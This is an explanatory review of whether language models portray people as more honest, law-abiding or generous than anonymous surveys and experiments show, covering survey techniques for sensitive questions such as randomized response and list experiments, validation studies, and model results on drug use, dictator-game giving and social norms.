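# Social desirability distortions in language models' picture of human behavior

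## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People sometimes use them to learn about other people. For example, a student might ask a chatbot how common cheating in exams is, or a market researcher might have a model fill in the same questionnaire a thousand times, each time as a different customer. In both cases, the output may portray people as more honest, law-abiding and generous than they turn out to be in anonymous surveys and experiments. Survey researchers know this distortion well from human respondents and call it social desirability bias. It is much less clear whether language models share it, and testing for it is awkward because even a simple question about conduct has more than one answer.

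### Four answers to one question

The usual source for the share of American adults who used an illegal drug in the past year is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. SAMHSA (2026), the US federal agency for substance abuse and mental health, based the latest edition on self-reports from more than 60,000 people aged 12 or older. In its detailed tables, the figure for adults in 2025 is 25.3%, or 66.9 million people.

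A survey records how many people say they use drugs. The number who actually do is a different figure, and nobody has it. Public text (news, court reports, forum posts, novels) would give an attentive reader some impression of how common drug use is, though there is no agreed way to turn that impression into a percentage. A language model will also produce a number when asked. These four can all differ, and a gap between any two of them can have a mundane explanation.

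One possible explanation for a low answer is a difference in definitions. The 25.3% includes marijuana and the misuse of prescription drugs. Without the people who used only marijuana, the figure falls to 22.6 million adults, or about 8.5%. A model that answers "around 9%" may therefore have read "illegal drug" more narrowly than SAMHSA does, rather than understated drug use to make people look better. The survey also covers only civilians living outside institutions, which excludes prisoners. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the total for illicit drugs does not count illegally made fentanyl, because the questions about it come later in the interview.

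Respondents may also be reluctant to answer truthfully. In 2025 the survey began asking adolescents aged 12 to 17 whether they had intentionally harmed themselves without trying to die, and it gave them an explicit option to decline. SAMHSA reports that 11.2% said yes, 2.9% were unsure and 5.6% did not want to say. If everyone in the last two groups had harmed themselves, the true share would be 19.7%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much uncertainty these responses leave. Refusals are at least visible in the data, while a false "no" can't be distinguished from a true one. Survey researchers have techniques for getting closer to the truth, but they are still working with self-reports rather than observations of behavior.

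### Prevalence, benchmark and signed error

Social desirability bias is a shift in answers away from the truth and toward what others approve of. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, lists drug use, sexual behavior and earnings as survey topics where this occurs. The first two are sensitive behaviors, meaning conduct that people have reason to hide because it is stigmatized, illegal or against a rule. Surveys can also undercount behavior because people forget or misread questions.

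Prevalence is the share of a population that does something in a stated period. The choice of period can change the figure a lot. In SAMHSA's tables, 16.0% of people aged 12 or older used cigarettes in the past year, and 49.9% had used them in their lifetime. A benchmark is the human figure, from an anonymous survey or an experiment, that researchers compare with a model's answer. Signed error is the model's figure minus the benchmark, in percentage points. Its sign shows whether the model's figure is above or below the benchmark.

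In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 300 used an illegal drug last year, so the true prevalence is 30%. Only 250 admit it on an anonymous questionnaire, which gives a benchmark of 25%. Local writers are twice as likely to mention a user's drug habits as a non-user's abstinence. The reporting ratio, which is how much more likely writers are to mention that a person does something than that a person doesn't, is therefore two. Users make up about 46% of the residents whose habits get into print, because the 300 users count double, as 600, against 700 non-users. A model asked what share of the town's adults used an illegal drug last year answers 28%.

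The signed error against the questionnaire is 28 − 25 = +3 points, and against actual conduct it is 28 − 30 = −2 points. The same answer makes the townspeople look slightly worse than they claimed to be but slightly better than they were. With real data, researchers can usually calculate only the first error. A small positive error on a sensitive behavior therefore does not prove that the model's picture of people is too negative, since the model's answer could be closer to the truth than the survey.

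The meaning of the sign depends on the behavior, since a negative error flatters people on drug use and a positive one flatters them on giving to charity. Much research drops the sign. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models against ten sets of US population data. These included the 2023 edition of the drug survey, with questions on whether people of a given age or race had ever used marijuana, cocaine or heroin. Such direct measurement of sensitive behavior is rare. But their score adds up the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the real one, so an estimate ten points too low gets the same score as one ten points too high. The scores therefore measure how far off the models were, but not whether they flattered people.

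### Estimating, simulating, explaining

Researchers give models three rather different jobs, and results from one often get quoted as if they held for the others.

The simplest task is a population estimate, in which the model estimates how many people do something. Another is to answer a survey as a particular person would, given a profile such as a 45-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree. A model used this way is a simulated respondent, and many simulated respondents form a silicon sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also describes a more detailed version, the "digital twin", which is based on one real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. The remaining task is to explain behavior, such as why a man left cash income off his tax return.

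A model can be good at estimating how common a behavior is and bad at simulating it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 25% of people use drugs, and a researcher has it answer as 1,000 simulated respondents, one at a time. For nearly every profile, "no" is the more likely answer. If the model gives the more likely answer each time, the silicon sample will contain almost no drug users. To get the sample right, the model has to vary its answers from person to person in the right proportion, which is a separate ability from stating that proportion.

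Plečko and colleagues came close to testing this. In one format they asked a yes/no question about a person, such as whether someone aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. If "yes" gets 0.01 and "no" gets 0.03, the model's implied prevalence is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. In the other format they asked for the probability directly and offered ranges to choose from. On a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally likely and 100 is statistically indistinguishable from the data, the best models averaged 22 in the yes/no format and 41 when asked for the probability. Both averages cover 75 tasks, from wages to arrests, not just drug use. A question about a person is also not quite the same as a question put to a simulated person, and the models (Llama 3, Gemma 3 and others of that generation) are now old. Still,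 the models' answers seem to reflect the same knowledge more accurately when the question asks for a number.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, found a similar split in the demographics of simulated people. When they repeatedly drew silicon samples of the US population from GPT, the gender balance and average age matched the 2020 population, but the samples overrepresented Black people and highly educated people, even where the model had accurate information about the real shares. These errors concern demographics rather than conduct, but a sample with the wrong mix of people can give the wrong prevalence of a behavior even if every simulated person answers well.

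Success at simulation in one setting may not carry over to another either. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. A model can correctly predict which way a treatment shifts behavior and still be useless for estimating how many people cheat without it. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that agreement with human data in one setting cannot guarantee that a model is free of systematic bias in the next.

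Explanation is the hardest of the three to check, because there are no prevalence tables for motives and people are often unsure of their own. Hullman and colleagues report that some researchers read the reasons models give for their choices in trust games (one player hands money to another, who may or may not return some) and look for beliefs and intentions that fit the choices. But this compares two outputs of the same model. Hullman and colleagues also describe a stricter approach, which turns the model's explanation into a new predictive model and measures its accuracy.

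A language model can add a flattering motive that the facts don't support. In a side experiment, Plečko and colleagues had a model turn records from the drug survey into short stories. One record described a 22-year-old man who had not smoked or drunk in the past month and had never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. The story described him as "preferring to stay clear of substances" and content with his choices. The record contains no motive, and he might have abstained because he was broke, ill or on probation. This is one story from an experiment with a different purpose, so it proves nothing about models in general. But it shows how a model could get every fact about a person's behavior right and still describe the person too kindly.

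These tasks all differ from asking a model about itself. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguished surveys that probe a model's own biases from surveys that use the model to emulate a human population. Models do skew their own personality scores toward desirable traits, as researchers told Stanford HAI, but a model that overstates its own virtues could still estimate past-year drug use correctly, at 25.3%.

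### Where a lean could come from

A base model is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers have not yet trained it to be polite or helpful. Its picture of people comes from what people have written, including survey tables.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and on human or AI feedback. Developers reward some answers over others, and the model can apply these preferences more broadly than they intended. For example, an assistant that has learned not to insult the user may also be reluctant to say unflattering things about people in general.

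Value modeling means estimating what people want or approve of from their behavior, their statements or a model's account of them. If the account contains too few drug users or liars, the error carries over into the estimate. Reward inference, the attempt to infer goals from choices, has the same problem.

There are two competing expectations about the direction of the error. One is that models make people look better than they are. People under-report what they are ashamed of, so the surveys and first-person accounts that a model learns from are already skewed, and assistant training then skews the model further in the same direction. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) summarizes work by Sun and colleagues, whose simulated group-level answers to opinion surveys came close to the real distributions on many items. The simulated answers were least accurate on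 socially sensitive topics, where they shifted toward the socially desirable side. In *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025) found that removing what they call censorship mechanisms made models better at predicting answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. That hints that post-training is a cause, though better prediction alone does not show the direction of the earlier errors. Both results concern attitudes and may not extend to behavior.

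The rival expectation is that models make people look worse than they are, because text dwells on wrongdoing. Reporters cover robberies but not the evenings without one, and few people post online that they did not take cocaine that day. Where the reporting ratio is well above one, as in the invented town, a model that took its frequencies directly from text would greatly overstate the conduct. How far real models do this is uncertain, since the same body of text may also contain SAMHSA's tables. For conduct that people keep hidden, the ratio could fall below one, and the same model would understate it.

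Training text could darken a model's picture of people and assistant training could flatter it, either on different tasks or on the same task, where the two effects would partly cancel. If text darkens the picture, the base model should already overstate wrongdoing. If assistant training flatters, a flattering lean should appear or grow between the base model and the assistant. The remaining possibility, that models simply repeat what people admit, is hard to test because such a model would match the survey with a signed error of zero while being wrong about actual behavior by exactly as much as the respondents were.

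Plečko and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions and found no substantial overall change in the scores. But these scores ignore the direction of an error, so a model whose estimates moved from ten points too high to ten points too low would score the same.

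## How surveys and experiments measure lying, cheating and drug use

To tell whether a model describes people as better behaved than they are, a researcher needs a roughly accurate estimate of how people behave. Such estimates are hard to get for sensitive behavior. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their solutions introduced new errors.

### Why people misreport, and what anonymity changes

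*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three motives for a false answer. The first is fear of material consequences, since a claimant who admits to benefit fraud could lose the benefit. The second is embarrassment in front of other people, including the interviewer. The third is the wish to protect one's self-image, so people may not want to admit something even on a form that nobody could trace.

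Anonymity can reduce the fear of punishment and embarrassment if respondents believe in it, but they may still answer in ways that let them think well of themselves. Respondents also have some reason to doubt that they are anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues cite work showing that the supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where academics recruit participants, could reveal workers' identities. They also cite an estimate that postal code, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of the US population.

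In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) list four conditions for expecting sensitivity bias. The respondent must have someone in mind, such as an interviewer, a spouse, the police or themselves. They must also think this person could learn their answer, believe this person prefers a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence for giving a different one. If any condition is missing, a direct question may work.

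The simplest way to reduce misreporting is to let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, without an interviewer. In *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the survey's design and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. In *Effects of interview mode on bias in survey measurements of drug use* (1998), Rogers, Miller and Turner cited three studies in which self-administered questionnaires substantially improved the reporting of drug use.

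The improvement can be modest. In one comparison, listed in a presentation hosted by the National Academies, the share of people admitting to a criminal conviction was 1.16 times as high by mail as face to face, which would raise a figure of 20% to about 23%. In a Norwegian experiment on the 2019 local election that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, overreporting of voting was 4.2% by phone and 2.8% on the web. Among people already known to have committed social security fraud, more confessed to an interviewer (25%) than to a computer (19%), but with groups of 99 and 47 people the difference could easily be chance.

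### Randomized response

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, which protects respondents by adding chance to their answers, so that a "yes" doesn't reveal whether someone has done what the question asks about.

Suppose the respondent turns a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability p, it points to the statement "I used an illegal drug last year". Otherwise it points to "I did not use an illegal drug last year". The respondent says "yes" if the statement is true and "no" if it is false, without revealing which statement came up. A "yes" could then come from a user who got the first statement or a non-user who got the second.

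The researcher doesn't know which of these happened in any single case, but does know p. If π is the true share of users, the share of "yes" answers, L, should be

L = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Here pπ is the share of people who use drugs and draw the sensitive statement, and (1 − p)(1 − π) is the share who don't and draw its opposite. Solving for π gives

π = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

This works for any p except 0.5, where the two statements are equally likely and the answers give no information about drug use. With p = 0.7 and 38% of respondents saying "yes", the estimated share who used drugs is (0.38 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20, or 20%, and no respondent has to reveal whether they used drugs.

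Randomized response makes the estimate less precise. If n people answer a direct question truthfully, the variance of the estimate is π(1 − π)/n, which is 0.16/n in this example. Under randomized response it is L(1 − L) / [n(2p − 1)²], or about 1.47/n, roughly nine times as large. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% interval around the estimate of 20% runs from about 17.5% to 22.5% for the direct question and from about 12.5% to 27.5% for randomized response. Randomized response would need about 9,200 respondents to match the precision of the direct question with 1,000.

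In a more statistically efficient version, the randomizing device determines some of the answers. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2010) describes one that uses two dice. A respondent who rolls 5 to 10 tells the truth, one who rolls 2, 3 or 4 says "yes" regardless, and one who rolls 11 or 12 says "no". Three quarters of respondents therefore answer truthfully. By the paper's variance formula, at a true prevalence of 20% the estimate would have about 2.4 times the variance of a direct question, instead of nine times. But some people who have done nothing wrong must now say "yes" to an accusation, and they may refuse.

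Disobedience can badly distort the estimate. In the spinner example, the formula divides by 0.4, so every percentage point of error in the "yes" rate becomes 2.5 points in the estimate. If nervous respondents push the "yes" rate down from 38% to 34%, the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. If the "yes" rate drops below 30%, the estimate turns negative. This happened in a study by John and colleagues (2018), in which 23% of participants lied about their current location. By Bursztyn and colleagues' account, 19% admitted it when the researchers asked directly, and randomized response produced an estimate of −26%. John and colleagues argue that the protection makes a question seem more sensitive, so respondents become more guarded.

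The older evidence generally favored randomized response. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues found six studies that could check individual answers. On average, 38% of answers were still wrong under randomized response, compared with 49% under other methods.

### List experiments and the crosswise model

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. The researcher splits respondents into two groups at random and gives one group a short list of harmless statements, such as owning a pet or having traveled abroad. The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports how many statements apply to them, but not which ones. If the average is 1.8 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, the sensitive statement applies to about 20% of people.

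Blair and colleagues describe a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections that used this design. The harmless items included seeing campaign posters and discussing the campaign with a chief. One group's list added receiving money from a party or politician, and another's added voting for someone because of the money. The list experiment and the direct question gave similar figures for receiving money, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for voting because of it. Apparently people were willing to admit taking the money but less willing to admit that it influenced their vote.

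List experiments need even larger samples than randomized response, because only half the respondents see the sensitive item and the other items add noise to the answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that under typical conditions the variance is about 14 times that of a direct question, so a researcher would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. A direct question with a small bias can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only when the direct question would be biased by more than 5.6 percentage points.

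Blair and colleagues conclude that biases are typically smaller than 10 percentage points, though some are larger. They collected 264 comparisons of list experiments with direct questions, many of them about political attitudes rather than conduct. Compared with list experiments, direct questions gave estimates that averaged 3.5 points lower, after correction, where researchers expected underreporting, and 12 points higher where they expected overreporting. For vote buying, which is conduct, the average gap was 8.4 points. The gaps varied enormously, and the comparison assumes that list experiments are accurate.

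An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, tested the assumptions behind list experiments in five published articles and found violations in most of the applications. By contrast, in Blair and colleagues' collection, 160 of the 166 experiments with enough data passed a test for whether the sensitive item changes answers to the other items. The two findings are compatible, because a list experiment can pass that test and still be distorted by careless answers.

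An and Liu's formulas show how careless answers bias a list experiment. If a share r of people in both groups pick a number at random, the estimate becomes π + r(1 − 2π)/2, where π is the true share of people who engage in the behavior. If that true share is 5% and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 14%. This error has nothing to do with shame, and it inflates the estimate for any behavior that fewer than half of people engage in.

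The crosswise model has the same weakness. Respondents read two questions together, for example whether they used an illegal drug last year and whether their mother's birthday falls in January, February or March. They say only whether their two answers are the same or different. This is appealing because neither response sounds like a confession. The birthday replaces Warner's spinner, with a probability of about one quarter, and the same formula estimates π.

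If nobody in the sample used drugs and everyone follows the instructions, 75% will say "same", because their mothers were born in other months and both answers are "no". If a fifth of respondents answer at random instead, the figure drops to 70%, which the formula converts into a drug-use rate of 10%. All ten points are false positives, meaning people who used no drugs but whom the method counts as users.

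Höglinger and Jann (2018) could check for false positives because they ran online games in which they could establish who cheated. They then asked players whether they had cheated, either directly or with one of three randomized techniques. In results tabulated by Bursztyn and colleagues, one technique counted 12% of honest players as cheats in a dice game and 11% in a prediction game, compared with 1% and 0% for the direct question. The table identifies the techniques only by number, but Höglinger and Diekmann had already reported in 2017 that false positives undermine the crosswise model.

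This is a problem for much of the literature, because researchers who couldn't check the true rate have often judged indirect methods by whether they yield higher figures. In the dice game, the technique that produced false positives gave an estimate of 14% when 6% had cheated. In the prediction game, it gave 15% when 27% had cheated, which was still closer than the direct question, which gave 2% when 24% had cheated. A researcher who saw only the estimates would have preferred this technique in both games, wrongly in the case of the dice game.

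### Checks against tests and records

Bursztyn and colleagues review only studies that can compare each person's answer with what that person did. The table below shows some of the direct questions, with the year of publication.

| Behavior and group | Did it | Admitted it | Denied it, among those who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion, firms in Uganda (2025) | 43% | 9% | 85% |
| Cheating in an online prediction game (2018) | 24% | 2% | 90% |
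| Cheating in an online dice game (2018) | 4% | 4% | 29% |
| Smoking, female soldiers (2023) | 26% | 19% | 33% |
| Smoking during pregnancy, Norway (2012) | 15% | 13% | 18% |
| Not voting, Norway (2022, elections from 1969 to 2021) | 14% | 11% | 26% |

In every row, at most 5% of the people or firms that had not done the thing falsely confessed to it. Nearly all the errors are denials, so direct questions usually understate sensitive behavior. The dice game's total is an exception, because a small share of its many honest players falsely confessed, which made up for the denials.

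The denial rates range from 18% to 90%, so there is no standard correction. They don't simply follow the seriousness of the act either, as cheating in an online game is hardly worse than smoking during pregnancy. One difference is that the Norwegian researchers tested the women's blood for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A woman who expects a blood test may see less point in lying on the form, so the test itself may have partly caused the low denial rate.

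People also exaggerate their good deeds. In one study in the review, 65% said they would return money they had received by mistake, but only 32% sent any of it back. In another, charity donors reported a median gift two thirds larger than the recorded median. A model that simply repeated what people say about themselves would therefore overstate their generosity.

Several validation studies include only people known to have done what they are asked about, so they cannot show whether a method also produces false positives. In such a study, a method that made every respondent say "yes" would score 100%. Among convicted offenders, 58% admitted to a conviction when asked directly and 60% under randomized response. In the study of social security fraud, where everyone in the sample was guilty, two forms of randomized response raised the share of confessions to 43% and 49%.

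In the mixed sample of Ugandan firms, randomized response gave an estimate of 30% for tax evasion, much closer to the true 43% than the direct question's 9%. However, the method also attributed evasion to 27% of the compliant firms. The error rates in the review imply that about half of the estimated evaders were compliant. The total improved partly because these false positives offset the evaders the method missed, and the errors may not offset each other in the next survey.

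### Figures to score a model against

The newest benchmark for drug use is the 2025 national survey, which SAMHSA published in July 2026. It estimates that 69.8 million people aged 12 or older, or about 24%, used drugs in the past year. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* reports that the estimate is based on 60,447 interviews, conducted in person or online. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. The survey's more complicated design makes the margin somewhat wider, but sampling error is a minor concern here.

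The year makes a larger difference. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US illicit drug use rose by 7.8 million people since 2021* puts illicit drug use at 22.2% in 2021, and marijuana use alone rose from 19% to 21.2% over the same four years. A model that answers "about 22%" may be out of date rather than biased toward a flattering picture of people.

Denial is a much bigger source of uncertainty, and it almost certainly makes the figure too low. If a share f of users say "no" and no one falsely says "yes", the true prevalence is the reported figure divided by 1 − f. If one user in five denies it, a reported 24% means a true prevalence of 30%. Blair and colleagues cite a finding from Tourangeau and Yan's review that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use. At those rates, the national survey's figure would mean that between 34% and 80% of Americans used drugs last year.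 The upper end is absurd, so denial rates from clinical samples don't carry over to a population whose most common drug is marijuana, now legal in many states. A true figure anywhere from 24% to the low thirties seems plausible, although no validation study of the survey's own respondents supports that range. As in the invented town, a model that answers 30% could be right even though its answer is six points above the survey's.

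Experiments measure cheating without asking people about their past conduct. In the most common design, participants roll a die in private, report the number and earn more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a fair die produces each number a sixth of the time, so a surplus of high numbers shows how much the group lied. Suppose that only a six pays and 40% of participants report one. If a share s of people would claim a six whatever they rolled, the expected rate of sixes is 1/6 + (5/6)s. Setting this equal to 40% gives an s of 28%. With 200 participants, that estimate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

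Measured cheating rates vary with the game participants play. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews this literature and cites a large meta-study by Gerlach and colleagues (2019), which found cheating rates of about 50% across die-roll tasks, games in which one player can mislead another, and tasks in which people report how many puzzles they solved. In individual experiments, the share of fully honest participants is usually between 40% and almost 70%, though one study found close to no cheating. In three of the experiments, between 2.5% and about 20% of participants lied as much as the rules allowed. In a single study by Höglinger and Jann, the cheating rate was about 5% in a dice game and about 26% in a prediction game. When John and colleagues let participants grade their own tests, more than half cheated.

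A researcher who asks a model "how many people cheat?" could therefore find an experiment to support almost any judgment of the answer's accuracy. The question has to describe the game, the payment and the chance of being caught, and the benchmark has to come from the same game. These rates could overstate or understate everyday cheating. Most of the games have no penalty and no obvious victim, which should encourage cheating, but the sums are usually small and participants know that researchers are studying their behavior.

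Rule-breaking outside the laboratory is harder to measure. The 43% figure for tax evasion comes from administrative data, which is better than a self-report, but it describes firms in Uganda and is weak evidence about households there or anywhere else. It may also be too low, because records can miss evasion that the authorities never noticed. For exam cheating, the closest validated figures are from John and colleagues' self-graded test, where 61% of one group cheated and 27% admitted it. That group had 66 people, so the 61% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Cheating was also unusually easy in this experiment, so the figure is probably too high for supervised exams.

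Everyday lying has the weakest benchmark, since there are no records of ordinary lies to check people's answers against. Estimates of lies per day depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so they are probably too low. The average can also misrepresent the typical person. If five people in a hundred told 20 lies each yesterday and everyone else told none, the average would be one lie per person. A model that answers "most people lie every day" would match that average but be badly wrong about most of the group. Researchers should therefore ask a model for the share of people who told no lies as well as the average.

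## What models say when asked how a population behaves

The obvious way to check whether language models flatter people is to ask them how many people lie, cheat in exams, evade taxes or have affairs, and compare their answers with anonymous surveys and experiments. No published study seems to have done this and reported whether the answers were too high or too low. The closest work on sensitive behavior covers drug use but doesn't report the direction of the errors. The closest work that does is about generosity, and its main results come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

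### Drug use, without the sign

Plečko and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, about drug use in subgroups of the US population, such as men with a college degree. It scored 0 out of 100 on each of eight tasks about marijuana, even when it could search the web.

A model can score 0 even when its error is fairly small. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than guessing 50% for every subgroup, or 0% or 100% for every subgroup if that is closer. Suppose that 40% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group have tried marijuana. Guessing 50% for both is off by 5 points on average, so a model that answers 34% and 44%, which is off by 6 points, scores 0.

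The answer format also makes the estimates less precise. The models chose among ranges five percentage points wide, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range, so they counted "0% to 5%" as 2.5%. This hides the difference between 1% and 4%, which is large for something as rare as heroin use.

Across all topics, the models captured little of how subgroups differ. A rule that gives every subgroup the overall average scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues note that all their models would score close to 0 if the scale started from that rule's score. The code is public, so someone could repeat the tests and record whether each estimate was too high or too low.

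### GPT-4 and the dictator game

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to share with a second player, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 versions of the game run in 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to a chatbot and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country facing the same decision. The chatbot had to estimate, with a margin of error, how many of them would make each choice.

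In one published reply, GPT-4 predicted that of 1,000 people dividing a $10 stake, 200 would keep it all, 300 would give away some but less than half, 350 would split it equally, 100 would give away more than half but not all, and 50 would give away everything. If the gifts were spread evenly within each range, people would give away 37.5% of the money on average.

Across the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% on average, while the real participants gave 30.6%. It therefore overestimated their generosity by about 12 points, and it guessed too high in 74 of the games. The error persisted when Capraro and colleagues looked only at English-speaking countries, or only at papers that were online before 2021, when GPT-4's training text ended. If the model had been recalling published results, it should have done better on the older papers, but publication date made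 no significant difference.

The full distribution of gifts was available for 41 of the studies. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a guess made with no knowledge of how people give, which spreads them evenly over the 11 possible gifts from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

| Share of the money given | Real participants | GPT-4's prediction | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% | 9.1% |
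| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% | 72.7% |

If gifts were spread evenly across all possible amounts, the average would be 50%, which is more than people give on average. A model that reproduced the human pattern only roughly, with predictions shifted toward an even spread, would therefore overestimate giving even if it had no bias about human generosity. GPT-4's figures for "nothing", "half" and "any other amount" fit this explanation, since each lies between the human figure and the figure for an even spread.

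The figure for "everything" doesn't fit, because GPT-4 predicted more than twice as many full givers as we would expect from either column. This also greatly affects the average. Moving 13 people in 100 from giving everything to giving nothing would lower average giving by 13 points, about the size of the whole error. GPT-4's predictions seem to reflect a specific false assumption that many people give away all their money, in addition to any vagueness.

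Two kinds of variant of the game gave similar results. In eight games, players could also take money from the other person. Real players took more than they gave on average, while GPT-4 predicted that they would give more than they took. In six others, players had to transfer everything or nothing, and the games differed only in the verb that described the choice. When the verb was "boost", 5% of real players acted altruistically and GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. With "steal", the figures were 29% and 55%. Hedging toward 50% could explain most of these errors too, but not all of the last one, because 55% is above 50%.

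Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did much worse than GPT-4 and often misunderstood the task. The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), uses 106 sets of instructions and adds a fourth chatbot, GPT-4o, which also underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. Both GPT models are now several generations old, and no replication with a model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared, so current models may do better or worse.

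### What people believe about each other's honesty

People overestimate dishonesty, which is a good reason to expect models to overestimate it too, even though GPT-4's error on generosity might suggest that they underestimate it.

*Beliefs versus Reality* (Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad) pooled 31 comparisons from 11 experiments in which participants could lie anonymously for money. Participants also estimated what percentage of other people would lie in the same situation, and on average they guessed 13.6 percentage points too high. The data come from 8,126 responses by 7,340 people, all recruited online in the United States (Dolan 2026, *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*).

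Most of the experiments used a version of the die-roll game in which participants thought of a number, watched a roll and reported whether they had guessed correctly. About 30% cheated. By Dolan's account, 63.5% of participants overestimated cheating by at least five points, and only about a quarter underestimated it. The pattern held whether or not participants had cheated. A separate group of 285 managers guessed higher still, at 55%. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Dishonesty* provides some support, since its participants in Turkey, Canada and South Africa also tended to overestimate their peers' dishonesty.

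Hedging could also explain some of the overestimate. People who have no idea how many others cheat may guess near 50%, which is too high when the truth is 30%. Hedging can't fully explain the managers' guess, which was above 50%.

Suppose a model learns and repeats what people commonly believe about each other. In these games it would answer that about 44% of people cheat when about 30% do, a signed error of roughly +14 points. This answer would be too cynical even if nobody had trained the model to be cynical. For the model to flatter people, something else would have to lower its answer by more than 14 points. An answer of 35% would be hard to interpret because it is less cynical than common opinion but still above the actual rate.

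People also write about themselves, and they tend to present themselves as honest. A model could repeat "I would never cheat" or "everyone cheats", perhaps depending on whether the question is about a person or a population.

Martuza and colleagues studied dishonesty, so their result doesn't tell us what people believe about giving in dictator games. GPT-4's overestimate of generosity could have been its own error or one it reproduced from popular belief.

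### Rational strangers

There is some evidence that models pick up people's expectations of each other, though it concerns decision-making rather than honesty. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* compared the choices of real people with the predictions of five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. The predictions were closer to expected value theory than the real choices were.

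Expected value is the average payoff of an option over many repetitions. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. Someone who cared only about expected value would choose the coin flip over a guaranteed $40, but many people would rather have the $40. A model that predicts people will choose the coin flip more often than they do overestimates how closely their choices follow expected value.

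People tend to make the same mistake of assuming that others are rational when interpreting their decisions, and the models' inferences from other people's decisions correlated highly with human inferences. The models therefore matched what people expect of others better than what people do. If the same were true of cheating, models would share the pessimism that Martuza and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the models in the rationality study are now old.

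Assuming that people are more rational than they are can mean underestimating how morally they behave. A player who only wants to maximize the expected payment lies whenever a lie raises the payment in a die-roll game with no penalty, and keeps everything in a dictator game. A model that applied this assumption to every game would predict too much cheating and too little giving. GPT-4 predicted too much giving, so either the assumption doesn't extend to dictator games or something stronger outweighs it there. A single tendency to overestimate people can't explain both the assumption of rationality and the excess giving, so models may overestimate people's arithmetic and their generosity for unrelated reasons.

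### Knowing the norm

Models are much better at predicting what people consider appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, that combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations. Americans had rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average rating.

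GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in average human ratings and were closer to those averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Later models did about as well, with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison with humans slightly favors the models, because each participant gave a personal rating while the models predicted the group's average. Some errors were also large. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.4. Still, predictions this accurate clearly reflect a lot of information about what Americans approve of.

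The ratings measure approval, though, and people often do things that they or others disapprove of, as with tax evasion among the Ugandan firms. A model that guessed how common a behavior is from how acceptable it is would badly underestimate such behavior, so good knowledge of norms could make its estimates worse. No study seems to have tested whether models estimate frequency this way.

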